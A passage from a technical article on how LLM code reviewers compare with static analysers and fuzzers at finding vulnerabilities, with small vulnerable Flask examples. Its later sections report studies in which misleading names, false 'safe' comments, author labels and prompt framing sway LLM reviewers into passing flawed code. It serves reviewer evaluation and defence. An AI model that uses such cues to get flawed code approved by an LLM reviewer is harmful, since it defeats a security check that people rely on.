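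Semgrep sells a scanner built to trace injection flaws, so it stood to benefit from this result. The models are also now well over a year old. The test supports the claim that these agents were bad at finding injection flaws, but it doesn't show that a scanner would have done better, because it includes no scanner results for the same applications.

Newer systems do better. *ABSENTIA* (Duarte, Oke and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sends an agent through a web application one endpoint at a time. On the injection flaws in the OWASP Benchmark, the system beat every other tool tested on Python code. On Java code, it came behind only CodeQL and the LLM-based tool IRIS. The benchmark programs are artificial, though, and a real application can spread a path over many more files.

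Taint analysis still has one clear advantage over language models, because its search doesn't stop at the first sink. The largest of the small JavaScript projects that Tal and colleagues tested deletes attached files in several places, each time using a stored file name that could point outside the upload folder. In five runs, Claude Opus 4.6 at its high setting missed every path traversal flaw that Snyk Code had reported in that project. The model found some representative problems but didn't work through all the repeated ones.

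Hard-coded secrets and weak cryptography can usually be found without tracing a path through the code. A pattern scanner can recognise an access key by its format, or the broken hash function MD5 by its name. LLM reviewers are also good at finding secrets. In another project that Tal and colleagues used, all 25 model runs found the database password. A scanner is cheaper, though, and it checks every file.

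A hand-written rule can record a fact about a cryptography library that a reviewer may forget. In Java, a program that asks for the `AES` cipher without naming a mode usually gets ECB, which encrypts identical blocks of data identically and so reveals patterns. The line looks fine, but a rule can flag it every time. Such rules are less reliable when the risk depends on what the code is for. MD5 is a poor way to protect passwords but is harmless for labelling cached files, and a rule that matches only the name can't distinguish the two uses.

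### A check that comes before decoding

A taint analyser can follow data all the way to a sink and still leave open whether the program is safe. OpenAI's *Why Codex Security Doesn’t Include a SAST Report* (2026) gives the example of an application that receives a web address, checks it against a pattern, decodes it and redirects the visitor there. In Flask, it might look like this:

```python
@app.route("/go", methods=["POST"])
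def go():
    target = request.get_json()["redirect_url"]
    if not re.fullmatch(r"/(?!/)[\w%./-]*", target):
        return "bad address", 400
    return redirect(unquote(target))
```

The pattern is meant to allow only addresses on the site itself, which begin with a single slash. It rejects two slashes at the start because browsers treat what follows them as the name of another site. `unquote` then decodes sequences such as `%2F`, which becomes a slash.

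An attacker supplies `/%2Fevil.example`. This passes the check, because the second character is a percent sign. Decoding turns it into `//evil.example`, and the visitor lands on the attacker's site. The repair is to decode the address first and check the result:

```python
target = unquote(request.get_json()["redirect_url"])
```

with `redirect(target)` at the end.

In both versions, data flows from the request through a pattern match and a decoding step to the redirect. If the analyser's rules list the pattern match as a guard, tracking stops there and the analyser reports neither version; otherwise it reports both. A taint label records that a visitor influenced the value, but not which strings the value can be, so it can't show whether what the match established still holds after decoding.

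A rule could distinguish these two versions by treating a checked value as untrusted again once it is decoded, but someone has to think of that for each combination of check and later change. Sanitisers have the same problem because each one protects only in some contexts, so it isn't enough for the analyser to record that one ran.

In 2024, one such mistake in Express, a popular JavaScript web framework, let malformed addresses get past common lists of permitted sites because of how the framework encoded addresses before redirecting (CVE-2024-29041). OpenAI uses these cases to explain why its security agent doesn't start from a scanner's report. Its post shows that the problem exists but gives no detection rates, so we don't know how often the agent solves it.

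LLM reviewers can make the same mistake. Every model that Neef and colleagues tested missed a WordPress flaw caused by a plugin editing text after escaping it. Running the code is a more reliable check. For example, a test can send `/%2Fevil.example` and record where the redirect goes.

### Memory errors and race conditions

Fuzzers are well suited to finding memory errors because these errors often crash the program. *VulnLLM-R* (2025) gives this as the reason fuzzing works well on buffer overflows, where a program writes past the end of the space it has reserved. A crash is a fault in almost any program, so a fuzzer can detect one without information about what the program is for. It would miss a web application returning the wrong customer's invoice, because that error doesn't cause a crash.

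Fuzzers miss memory errors that need an unusual input or sequence of steps. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026) cites a memory flaw in SQLite, a widely used database, that extensive fuzzing had missed. Google's Project Zero found it with a language model that could use a debugger, browse the code and run programs. One example doesn't show how often this happens, but it is a reason to check important C code with both a fuzzer and a language model.

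Race conditions are harder to catch because they depend on timing as well as input. *Taking Time Out of TOCTOU* (Naeem and Henry, 2026) studies time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) races, in which something can change after a program checks it but before the program uses it. One of its cases is an old flaw in runc, a program that sets up containers (isolated environments for running software). runc checked that a folder was inside the container and then attached storage at that path. Between those two steps, an attacker could swap the folder for a link to files on the host machine.

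The gap was typically no more than 28 microseconds. In 2,000 ordinary runs, the attack succeeded 603 times (about 30%). When Naeem and Henry paused runc just before it used the path and made the swap during the pause, the attack succeeded in all 100 runs. Other races are far harder to exploit. For one that they cite, success rates on four systems ranged from less than one in a million to 12%.

A test for a race condition can make vulnerable code look fixed if the attacker's change takes effect too late. Two checkers that looked only at the outcome labelled the vulnerable version of runc as fixed in 800 trials where the attacker's swap hadn't taken effect in time. Naeem and Henry avoid this by requiring evidence that the swap happened before the use. But someone must first specify the use, the attacker's change and the evidence to look for, so the method is better at confirming and retesting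 a known race than at finding new ones.

Static analysers don't rely on a race happening during a run, and Infer can look for data races between threads. But rules for data races don't cover cases where another program swaps a folder between two operations. LLM reviewers can look for both kinds of race, though three of the five commercial models Thornton tested missed a race in a short program.

### Missing authorisation

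Almost every web application has code like this, adapted from an example by Duarte and colleagues:

```python
@app.route("/invoice/<int:number>")
@login_required
def show_invoice(number):
    bill = Invoice.query.get_or_404(number)
    return {"customer": bill.customer, "total": bill.total}
```

Users have to log in, and the query is safe from injection, but any logged-in user can read any invoice by changing the number in the URL. The fix adds a condition that the invoice must belong to the current user's account.

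No general rule can determine whether this code is wrong, because the same lines would be correct in an application where all users share their invoices. A scanner can check that the code has a login guard, which it does. It could also flag every query that selects a record by its number, but most of those alerts would be useless.

Duarte and colleagues tested static analysers and language models on 30 published access-control flaws in 25 web applications. CodeQL and Semgrep found none of the flaws, although Semgrep raised 6,398 alerts on the vulnerable versions. An agent using MiniMax-2.5 found 3 when asked only to audit each application. Their system, which made the same model work through every endpoint and state what each should guarantee, found 19. It stopped reporting 17 of those 19 once the developers had fixed the code. A stronger model judged 51% of the system's findings to be real.

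The unguided agent did badly mainly because it didn't look in enough places. The applications had a median of 220 endpoints, but the agent used an average of only 59 of its 200 allowed steps, and in 24 of the 30 runs it stopped because it declared itself finished. Semgrep's *3.5x more true positives* (2026) reports the same weakness in newer models, which judge individual endpoints well but overlook up to 90% of them. Semgrep benefits from this finding because its product supplies a list of endpoints, but the finding agrees with the independent test.

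When researchers point an agent at the right endpoint, the results are much better. Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Suspected Until Inspected*, ran Claude Code and Codex, both using a DeepSeek model, on 69 endpoints before and after a repair. These figures are averages over 35 projects:

| | Vulnerable versions flagged | Repaired versions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL (not run on Go code) | 0% | 0% |
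| Semgrep | 17% | 16% |
| Claude Code | 92% | 12% |
| Codex | 97% | 23% |

Semgrep raised alerts almost as often on repaired code as on vulnerable code, so its alerts gave almost no information about the flaw. CodeQL's result was zero because none of its queries for these languages checks who owns an object. Writing such queries would require a description of each application's policy.

A model can miss a flaw when the code contains a permission check that looks right but doesn't work. Yang and colleagues found such a check in a business-intelligence application, where users can delete their access tokens (credentials that let other programs log in for them). Before deleting a token, the code uses a permissions library to check that the user may do so. But it gives the library the current user's identity as the token's owner, without looking up the actual owner. The check therefore always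 passes, and any user who learns a token's identifier can delete it. A model given only the endpoint's code reported no flaw, and when asked whether anything restricted the deletion, it cited this check. Both coding agents, which could read the whole project, found the flaw.

### Faulty business logic

Sometimes the rest of a project shows what rule a function should follow. In libvirt, a program for managing virtual machines, one function let clients with read-only access change a timeout, and setting it to zero could disrupt the service. *Antaeus* (Armillotta, Romandini and colleagues, 2026) points out that every line of the function is correct. The flaw is visible only when the function is compared with similar ones, which reject read-only clients.

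Their system makes such comparisons across a project. On 35 C and C++ projects with known access control or information exposure flaws, it found 20 of the flaws, while Claude Opus 4.8 working alone as an agent found 7. It also produced more false findings for each known flaw it found, about 87 compared with the agent's 34. Some of these "false" findings may be real flaws that nobody has reported yet.

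Other rules have no parallel elsewhere in the code. Suppose a shop's code lets a customer use the same voucher twice. The code may handle data safely and check that the customer is logged in, and the shop may even have intended to allow the second use. An LLM reviewer can guess from the word "voucher" that it should normally work only once, but it can't confirm this unless someone has written the rule down. Once the rule is written down, an ordinary test can try the voucher twice, and a fuzzer can check the rule over many sequences of purchases and refunds.

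Mistakes in business logic are especially expensive in smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. *LogicScan* (2026) reports that static analysis handles this logic poorly and that earlier methods based on language models often give unstable results.

### Different findings from identical runs

Language models can also miss a flaw in one run and find it in the next. In its 2025 test, Semgrep repeated the search for missing ownership checks three times on three of the applications. On one of them, the identical runs produced 3, 6 and 11 findings, which only partly overlapped. Semgrep suspects that the agent loses details when it summarises earlier work to make room for more code.

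Models from 2026 still vary between runs. Galea Curmi and Wilde ran 24 combinations of model and agent software twice on the same production code. Depending on the combination, an average run found between 68% and 91% of the confirmed vulnerabilities that the two runs found together. The best combination found 160 of the 265 vulnerabilities that at least one combination found, and 38 came from only one model.

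Repeated scans of the same code can report similar numbers of findings but not the same findings. In *The History Is the Detector* (2026), ten identical scans of Pillow, a Python image library, each reported between 125 and 147 findings. On average, three scans together reported only 75.8% of the distinct findings from all ten, and five reported 85.7%. By these figures, a single scan reports between half and three fifths of that combined total, which includes false findings as well as real ones.

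The variation also depends on the model and its settings. In the test by Tal and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its medium setting reported 60 findings that Snyk Code had not, and 37 appeared in only one of five runs. Claude Opus 4.6 at the same setting reported 5, all of which appeared more than once. A team can therefore learn more from repeated scans of its own code than from an average across models.

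Repeating a scan helps only with flaws that the model sometimes finds. If each run has a 60% chance of finding a flaw, and the runs are independent, three runs have a 94% chance of finding it at least once (1 − 0.4³). Duarte and colleagues ran their system five times on each of eight smaller applications. It found four of the known flaws every time, two sometimes and two never. One run found 68% of the flaws on average, and all five together found 75%.

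Giving the model a fixed procedure can make it more consistent. Armillotta and colleagues ran every system three times and counted only the flaws that a system found at least once. Their system, which follows a fixed procedure, found a given flaw in more than 85% of runs on average. Agents that chose their own path through the code did so in under 60%.

A scanner with fixed rules repeats its mistakes, but that consistency makes its results easier to track. Many teams use software that marks a finding as fixed when it disappears from the next scan. With an LLM reviewer, the finding may have disappeared by chance, and if it returns, the software opens a duplicate report. A team should therefore close such a finding only after someone has checked the code or a test has shown that the attack no longer works.

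## Testing whether names and context sway an LLM reviewer

A tester can check whether a cue sways an LLM reviewer by changing only that cue and comparing the reviewer's verdicts on the same code. Researchers have done this with names, comments, author labels and the wording of the request. Most renaming studies use older models and ask them to explain code or predict its output, so they are only indirect evidence about security reviews. The best evidence on context comes from studies of newer models giving security verdicts.

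### The paired cue test

The tester renames `safe_id` to `v1` in one copy of the Flask handler and to `unchecked_id` in another, which makes three versions with the original. The tester then makes the same three versions of the repaired handler. A reviewer that responds only to what the code does will flag all three unrepaired versions and pass all three repaired ones.

One handler is weak evidence, so suppose the tester has 200 flawed functions, each in one version with its original names and another with misleading names. The reviewer flags 18 of them only under the original names and 6 only under the misleading names. Recall is therefore six percentage points lower with misleading names (12 of 200 functions). McNemar's test, the usual test for paired verdicts, uses only the 24 functions whose verdict changed. If names made no difference, each change would be equally likely in either direction,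 and a split at least as uneven as 18 to 6 would occur about 2.3% of the time.

A cue could also change some verdicts in one direction and others in the opposite direction, leaving recall unchanged. But if two runs on identical code also disagree on about 24 functions, the total number of changes is not evidence that names matter, though changes mostly in one direction still would be.

The repaired versions help distinguish a reviewer that has become better at telling flawed code from sound code from one that has only become more willing to flag code. Suppose a reviewer flags 60% of flawed functions and 50% of repaired ones, and a new instruction raises these figures to 80% and 70%. The reviewer flags more code but is no better at discriminating, because the gap is still ten points. If the second figure had stayed at 50%, the reviewer would have become better at discriminating. A study that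 tested only flawed code would show the same gain in recall in both cases. The gap is a rough measure, since it also shrinks when a reviewer flags almost everything or almost nothing.

The tester should read the reviewer's reasons as well as its verdicts, because a reviewer can correctly flag a flawed function without finding the flaw. For example, it might flag `find_user` only for a missing docstring.

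### Neutral names and misleading names

Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) ran the most careful renaming test, in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*. They gave each function several sets of names, including neutral placeholders such as `func0` and `var1` and misleading names taken from an unrelated function. The main models, GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2, are now old, and the tasks involved code comprehension, not security.

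In one task, the model saw a function and two descriptions. One description was correct, and the other belonged to the function that had supplied the misleading names. The table shows how often each model chose the correct one:

| | Original names | Neutral names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 92.8% | 81.4% | 52.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.6% | 98.6% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 99.0% | 98.6% | 78.7% |
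| GPT-4o-mini | 99.0% | 99.0% | 76.1% |

Three of the four models did as well, or nearly as well, with neutral names as with meaningful ones, so they could work out what the code did. But when the names suggested a wrong description, these models chose it for more than a fifth of the functions. Losing a useful cue can't explain that drop in accuracy, because the neutral names had removed the same cue.

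Misleading names also affected what the models wrote. When a function's names came from another function, the models' summaries were more similar to that other function's description than to random descriptions, though they were most similar to the correct one. In a code-completion example, GPT-3.5-turbo received the start of a function that computes how far numbers lie from their average. It finished the function correctly with the original names or neutral ones. When the function was called `even_odd_count`, the model wrote code to count even and odd numbers, although the line it had been given computed an average.

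Shen and colleagues then tried to remove the effect. They either showed the models examples of renamed code, or warned them that names might have been altered and told them to substitute neutral ones before answering. Both measures narrowed the gap between results with original and misleading names, but neither closed it. The researchers also fine-tuned the small model CodeT5, training it further on code with neutral names. Its score for summaries of misleadingly named code rose from 11.7 to 15.0, but its score on code with the original names fell from 22.6 to 20.9.

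Names mattered much less when the surrounding code determined the answer. In a separate test, three models had to state the type (such as a number or a list) of each of 317 variables whose type followed from nearby lines. Renaming the variables changed accuracy by between −3.2 and +2.2 points, and none of these changes was statistically significant.

A security reviewer that can see line 12 of the handler, where the visitor's text comes in, can work out that `safe_id` isn't safe. If it sees only the two lines of `find_user`, the name is its only evidence of what happened to the value earlier, so trusting the name is reasonable, though wrong in this case. A reviewer should therefore be easier to mislead with isolated functions than with a whole project, although no renaming study here has compared the two directly.

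Names can also mislead a model when nobody has tampered with them. In *Combining Static Code Analysis and Large Language Models Improves Correctness and Performance*, a 2026 study of algorithm recognition, replacing the original names with random ones raised the models' overall F1 score by 3 to 10 points. One possible reason is that some original names were too general or wrong, such as a method called `sort` that didn't use the sorting algorithm in question.

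### Removing names altogether

Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, tested how well models understand code without meaningful names. GPT-4o recognised a Python class as the game Minesweeper when the class had its original names. After the names were replaced, GPT-4o no longer recognised the game and described updates to a grid line by line. Across a set of such classes, another GPT-4o model acting as judge scored its summaries at 87.3 out of 100 with the original names and 58.7 without them. DeepSeek V3's score fell by 11 points. Scores barely changed for solutions to programming contests, where most variables already have names of one or two letters.

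Whether a function needs an ownership check depends on its purpose, and a name like `show_invoice` is good evidence of it. Stripping names to avoid bias could therefore make an LLM reviewer worse at finding missing authorisation.

Changing names also usually lowered accuracy at predicting a program's output, which should not depend on names. On complex Python classes, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 76.6% to 70.2% with neutral names and to 71.1% with misleading ones. There were only 37 of these tasks, so each drop amounts to two or three tasks. Names made of easily confused characters sometimes lowered accuracy more, with DeepSeek V3 falling from 90.0% to 69.3%. Llama 4 Maverick did slightly better with neutral names.

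Memory may explain part of the loss. Le, Pham and colleagues changed the inputs of published programs so that the correct output changed. On nine of the contest programs, Llama 4 Maverick gave the old output, which suggests that it remembered the answer. This happened on five programs with hard-to-read names and on three with misleading names. Memory could also affect security tests that use published vulnerabilities. If a reviewer finds fewer flaws after renaming, the new names may have misled it or stopped it from recognising a flaw it had seen in training. Testing on recent or private code would help to distinguish these explanations.

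### Human readers

People rely on names too. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) compared small language models with 50 computer science students from an earlier study. Both groups predicted the output of 20 short functions.

| | Original names | Neutral names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.8% | 64.2% | 51.8% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 45.0% | 44.0% | 34.2% |
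| All students | 40.5% | 38.7% | 38.0% |
| Most experienced students | 40.5% | 44.0% | 55.6% |

The two strongest models lost 10 to 12 points when misleading names replaced neutral ones. Students overall lost less than one point, and the most experienced students did better. Le, Nguyen and Nguyen take this as a sign that experienced programmers rely more on structure. But these experienced students were few and still undergraduates, so the size of their gain is uncertain. The models tested have at most eight billion parameters, probably far fewer than a current commercial reviewer.

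Misleading names did more harm here than in the output tests on GPT-4o and the other larger models, where they were often no worse than neutral names. Larger models may be better at ignoring a false name once they trace the code step by step, but this comparison is weak because the two studies used different programs.

### Judges that approve more code

*Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a job closer to reviewing. Each model had to decide whether a solution to a programming task was correct. The researchers collected 200 tasks in each of five languages, with one correct and one wrong solution per task. They then edited the solutions in ways that did not affect the result, by adding a comment, replacing variable names with 24 random letters, or inserting functions that the program never used.

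Because the study reports accuracy separately for correct and wrong solutions, it is possible to work out how willing a judge was to approve code. These are the rates for GPT-4o on Python:

| Change to the code | Correct solutions approved | Wrong solutions approved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 36.9% | 47.8 points |
| Comment: the code is correct | 92.2% | 49.0% | 43.2 points |
| Comment: an expert wrote it | 84.6% | 39.2% | 45.4 points |
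| Comment: a beginner wrote it | 79.6% | 29.0% | 50.6 points |
| Comment that misstates the task | 60.5% | 17.5% | 43.0 points |
| Random variable names | 87.3% | 44.6% | 42.7 points |

The comments mostly changed how often GPT-4o approved solutions. A comment that only claimed the solution was correct raised approvals of both right and wrong solutions, and a comment describing a different task lowered both by about 20 points. The gap between the two approval rates changed by five points or less, and with 200 solutions of each kind, some of that change could be chance.

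Random names made the judges more lenient, even though such names make code harder for people to read. Claude 3.5 Sonnet approved 19.3% of the wrong Python solutions with their original names and 31.0% with random ones. Gemini 2.0 Flash became more lenient once names had two random letters, and its leniency grew as the names got longer. Moon and colleagues suggest that judges may take long names as a sign of sophistication, but they didn't test this.

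They also told Gemini to write test cases and judge the code against them. The average shift on wrong solutions fell from 8.4 to 4.1 points, but accuracy on unaltered code also fell, from 71.6% to 66.8%. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and judging correctness is a different task from reviewing security. A team can still make the same table for its own reviewer by counting how often it passes repaired and flawed code.

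### Renaming and security verdicts

Few studies directly test whether names affect security verdicts. *LLMxCPG* tested random parameter names on its own detector, which was fine-tuned from a 32-billion-parameter model. The detector receives only the lines that an analysis tool selects as relevant, and it labels code vulnerable if the estimated probability of a vulnerability exceeds a threshold.

On one set of programs, renaming left the results unchanged to three decimal places. On a second set, recall rose from 45% to 47.5%, a difference of one function out of 40. On the third, SVEN, recall fell from 95% to 70%. The reported precision and recall imply that the false-positive rate also fell, from about 75% to just under 60%. Most of the lost recall therefore reflects the detector flagging less code overall, and choosing a new threshold might recover much of it. But the gap between recall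 and the false-positive rate shrank from about 20 points to about 12, so renaming probably also made the detector somewhat worse at telling flawed code from sound code.

An agent that can explore a whole repository may depend less on names. *AgentXploit* (2026) tests a system that searches AI agent software for vulnerabilities. The test used 20 projects, each in its original form and in an altered version with functions, classes and local variables renamed, comments removed and the relevant files moved. Three runs on each version gave 60 pairs of runs. The system succeeded in 71.7% of runs on the original code and 68.3% on the altered code. In four pairs it succeeded only on the original code, and in two only on the altered code, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But 60 pairs are too few to rule out a real drop of around ten points, and the test didn't use deliberately misleading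 names.

Results for a 2026 frontier model are less reassuring, though they don't isolate the effect of names. *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' success on different versions of programs with the same vulnerability. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 63.3% of attempts on the original code, 49.7% after simple rewrites, which include renaming, and 36.8% after the kind of reorganisation programmers do routinely. The structure of code, such as which file a step is in, may therefore matter more to current agents than names do.

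A brief search found no study that changed only the names in code and compared a 2026 frontier model's security verdicts before and after. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) provides the nearest evidence, though from a different task. It reports that Claude Opus 4.6 kept wrong but plausible names when it reconstructed code. A model may keep a wrong name even if it analyses the code correctly, so whether `safe_id` would change a current commercial reviewer's verdict is an open question. A team can test this on its own reviewer with the paired test.

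### Author labels, task wording and earlier verdicts

Along with the code, an LLM reviewer usually receives other context, which may include the pull request's title, its description and the results of earlier checks. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested whether such context changes security verdicts when the code stays the same.

They used eight models, including GPT 5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main test set has 435 vulnerable C and C++ functions and the repaired version of each. Another 2,212 vulnerable functions in Java and Python showed whether the effects depended on the language. For each kind of context, the researchers wrote a reassuring and an alarming version:

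- The author was a principal security engineer who had worked at Google's Project Zero, or a newly hired junior developer.
- The prompt mentioned the delays that false alarms cause, or the damage from a missed vulnerability.
- An automated analysis had marked the code as safe, or as vulnerable.

They also tried a second wording of each prompt. For example, they asked the model to verify that code followed security guidelines in one version, and asked it for possible violations in the other.

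Average susceptibility was 33.2% for the framing of the task, 23.5% for an earlier verdict and 18.4% for author labels. Susceptibility is the difference in recall between the reassuring and alarming versions, divided by recall under a neutral prompt, so the first figure does not mean that a third of all verdicts changed. If a model finds 60% of flaws under a neutral prompt, 50% under the reassuring one and 70% under the alarming one, its susceptibility is 20/60, or 33%.

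The averages hide large differences between models. Each cell in this table gives the change in recall, then the change in the false-positive rate, in points, when the alarming version replaced the reassuring one in the C and C++ test.

| | Junior developer, not security engineer | Cost of missed flaws, not of false alarms | Marked vulnerable, not safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | −4.4 / −5.8 | +21.5 / +21.7 | −9.3 / −10.9 |
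| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.7 / −1.6 | +13.6 / +18.7 | +28.1 / +32.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +3.8 / +3.4 | +19.9 / +20.6 | +4.3 / +5.3 |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | +21.6 / +23.5 | +25.5 / +29.9 | +27.7 / +24.4 |
| Llama 3.3 | +17.6 / +18.4 | +35.0 / +36.8 | +40.9 / +44.6 |

Author labels hardly affected the three commercial models but had a large effect on the open ones. Framing affected every model. Compared with a neutral prompt, the warning about missed flaws barely changed recall, asking for violations raised it by 16 points, and mentioning delays lowered it by 25 points on average. A team that adds a sentence about keeping the pipeline moving could therefore miss another quarter of its vulnerable functions.

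GPT 5.2 responded to author labels in the opposite direction from what was expected. In the paired verdicts, it flagged 23 vulnerable functions only when the security engineer was named as the author, and 5 only when the junior developer was. A split that uneven would occur by chance about once in 1,100 tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed 27 of 435 verdicts, 15 in one direction and 12 in the other. Shahriar and colleagues interpret this as two opposing effects that cancel out, but ordinary variation between runs could also explain so few changes and so even a split.

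#### More alarms, the same precision

The two numbers in each cell of the table are close. Across all 48 combinations of model, cue and wording, a one-point rise in recall went with a 0.994-point rise in the false-positive rate, and precision stayed between 0.49 and 0.55. The context changed how often the models flagged code but had little effect on their ability to tell flawed versions from repaired ones.

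The reviewer was poor at telling vulnerable functions from the others to begin with. Half of the functions are vulnerable, so flagging at random would give a precision of 0.50. The two versions of a function may differ by a single condition, and *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that language models rarely judge both versions of a pair in this dataset correctly. When a reviewer can barely distinguish the two versions, almost anything that makes it flag more of the vulnerable ones will also make it flag more of the others. The flat precision is therefore good evidence that alarming context doesn't help with hard cases, but weaker evidence about code whose flaws the reviewer can recognise.

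It's also debatable whether all of this is bias. Code by a beginner may be more likely to contain a flaw, and a warning about breaches gives the reviewer reason to think that missing a flaw would be serious. In both cases, a careful person who was unsure about a function might reasonably flag it more readily, and would then also flag more code that has no flaw. Shahriar and colleagues reply that closer inspection should not produce more false alarms, but that holds only if inspection can settle whether the code is flawed.

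The models' reasons are stronger evidence of a problem. GPT 5.2 called nine vulnerable functions safe under both the neutral prompt and the junior-developer label, then called them vulnerable when told that a security engineer had written them. It identified the real flaw in two of the nine, identified part of it in two more, and was clearly wrong about the other five. In one case it reported a dangling pointer that didn't exist and missed an input that could crash the program.

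Context affected recall more for flaws that require reasoning about a program's state than for flaws with a recognisable pattern. Author labels shifted recall by an average of 17.0 points for the first group and 8.6 for the second, and earlier verdicts shifted it by 16.8 and 10.5. The grouping is partly a matter of judgement, and it puts race conditions among the recognisable patterns, although they can be very hard to find. Mentioning delays from false alarms in the prompt lowered recall by 27 to 30 points for both groups, and the difference between them disappeared.

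### Why false comments made little difference to Thornton's reviewers

These results seem to conflict with Thornton's finding that comments falsely describing code as safe barely changed detection in 100 short vulnerable programs, but both can hold because the tests differ in several important ways. Shahriar and colleagues themselves note that recent models resist misleading comments inside code.

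The first explanation is difficulty. The commercial models found about nine in ten or more of the flaws in Thornton's test when the code had no comments, and a false comment has little influence on a reviewer that has already seen the unsafe line. On the functions in the other test, the models were close to guessing, so a slight influence could change their verdicts. Verdicts on flaws that need reasoning were also easier to sway, which fits this explanation. The effect of the prompt about delays doesn't fit, because it suppressed reports of even the recognisable flaws.

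The kind of cue may explain that exception. A model can check a comment that a query is safe against the next few lines, but it can't check who wrote the code. A sentence about the harm from false alarms describes the user's priorities rather than the code, and developers train models to act on those priorities. Comments had a large effect on the judges in Moon and colleagues' study, so the location of a cue can't be the whole explanation. However, those models were older, and the errors were in program logic, which is harder to check by reading the code.

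The two studies also scored answers differently. Thornton gave credit when an answer contained a keyword for the flaw. In the context study, the model had to choose between "safe" and "vulnerable" and explain its choice in ten words or fewer, which may have limited its reasoning. If a reviewer mentioned an SQL injection but played it down and called the code safe, Thornton would give it credit and the context study would count it as a miss. Thornton also tested only flawed programs, so could not have detected whether a comment made the models flag sound code less often.

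A sample of 100 programs is too small to reveal a small effect in a single model. Even if false comments only hid flaws, they would have to change at least six verdicts for McNemar's test to give a p-value below the usual 0.05.

A team can withhold most of these cues from its reviewer. The first review can leave out author names, praise in the pull request's description and earlier verdicts, but it is worth keeping a description of what the change is meant to do. Telling the model to ignore everything but the code did not reliably work in Shahriar and colleagues' tests. Every request needs some wording, so the team should choose it by measuring recall and false alarms on its own code, then keep it fixed. If the wording does change later, even just to make it more polite, the team should measure again.

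## Testing whether names sway a static analyser

Renaming a local variable should not change what a static analyser reports, because most of its rules don't refer to the names programmers choose. Some rules do, and a tester can find them by running the analyser on a renamed copy of the code. This takes less work than testing an LLM reviewer, because a deterministic analyser needs only one run on each version. If a single alert appears or disappears after a consistent renaming, the new names caused it.

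The tester should match alerts by rule and position in the code, because many messages quote variable names and so differ even when the verdict is the same. Renaming a variable can also make an old alert look new in a team's records if the alert's message quotes that variable. This can happen with Infer, for example, which matches old and new alerts by type and message.

### Why most renaming has no effect

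A data-flow analyser starts by working out which variable each name refers to. Compiler writers call this link a binding. The mentions of `raw` on lines 12 and 13 of the Flask handler have the same binding, so the analyser treats them as one variable. If another function also had a variable called `raw`, the analyser would treat it as a separate variable.

Taint then spreads along the edges of the data-flow graph. Line 12 assigns the visitor's text to `raw`, which creates an edge from the text to `raw`. If the programmer had called the variable `v1` or `already_checked`, the assignment would have created the same edge, and the search would have reached the same sink.

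The argument fits in one equation. If *P* is a program, *ρ* a consistent renaming and *A*(*P*) the alerts that the analyser raises on *P*, then

*A*(*ρ*(*P*)) = *ρ*(*A*(*P*))

Renaming identifiers in the code changes only the names in the analyser's report, not which alerts it raises. The same is true of many syntax-tree rules, including the Semgrep pattern for queries built by joining strings.

The equation holds only if the analyser works as designed and none of its rules mentions a name that the renaming changes, but each of these conditions sometimes fails.

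### Rules that depend on names

An analyser needs names to recognise functions whose code it doesn't inspect. Cao and colleagues explain that each of CodeQL's library models for JavaScript applies to a particular function, form of call and argument position, and that a call in any other form gets no model. In the Flask handler, the analyser has to recognise `request.args` as a source and `execute` as a sink. A consistent renaming doesn't change these names, because they belong to libraries, so relying on them causes problems only when the analyser's list of known functions is incomplete, as with the Linux kernel's own memory allocators.

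Teams also write rules for functions in their own projects, such as a function that cleans text before it reaches the database. If a programmer renames one of these functions, a refactoring tool that updates every call will usually not update the analyser's rules.

Other rules use a name as evidence of what a value means. A password and a customer's nickname are both strings, and the data-flow graph doesn't show which is which. GitHub's *Module HeuristicNames* documents the patterns that CodeQL for Python uses to find names that may indicate passwords or authorisation keys, other secrets, certificates, account information and private data. A further pattern excludes names suggesting that the data is hashed or encrypted. If a programmer stored a plain-text password in a variable called `encrypted_password`, a check that relied on these patterns would probably ignore it. A reassuring name can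 therefore mislead a static analyser, much as `safe_id` might mislead an LLM reviewer.

SonarSource, the company behind SonarQube, has a rule for hard-coded credentials in YAML, a format for configuration files. The rule searches database connection strings for passwords and compares variable names with a list of patterns. In SonarSource's example, the value of `password` is `qwerty123`, and the same password also appears inside a web address. Renaming the variable would defeat only the name check, because the address would still contain `password=`, which the program reading it may require.

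### Four renamings of one program

The following version of the Flask application has a second page and a hard-coded password. It leaves out the imports and the database set-up, so the line numbers differ from those in the earlier listing.

```
 1  admin_password = "plover-4471"
 2
 3  def clean_id(text):
 4      return str(int(text))
 5
 6  def find_user(safe_id):
 7      return db.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE id = " + safe_id)
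 8
 9  @app.route("/user")
10  def show_user():
11      raw = request.args.get("id")
12      wanted = raw.strip()
13      return {"users": find_user(wanted).fetchall()}
14
15  @app.route("/member")
16  def show_member():
17      number = clean_id(request.args.get("id"))
18      return {"users": find_user(number).fetchall()}
```

The page `/user` still has the injection flaw. The page `/member` is safe from injection because `clean_id` either returns a whole number or stops with an error. The password on line 1 is a separate flaw, since anyone who can read the code can read the password.

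Suppose the team checks this file in three ways. Bandit looks for queries built by joining strings. Semgrep's paid version, which can track data across functions, runs a taint rule that lists `clean_id` as a sanitiser. A third rule, similar to SonarSource's but for Python, looks for strings assigned to variables whose names suggest a password. Going by the tools' documentation, the four renamings should have these effects:

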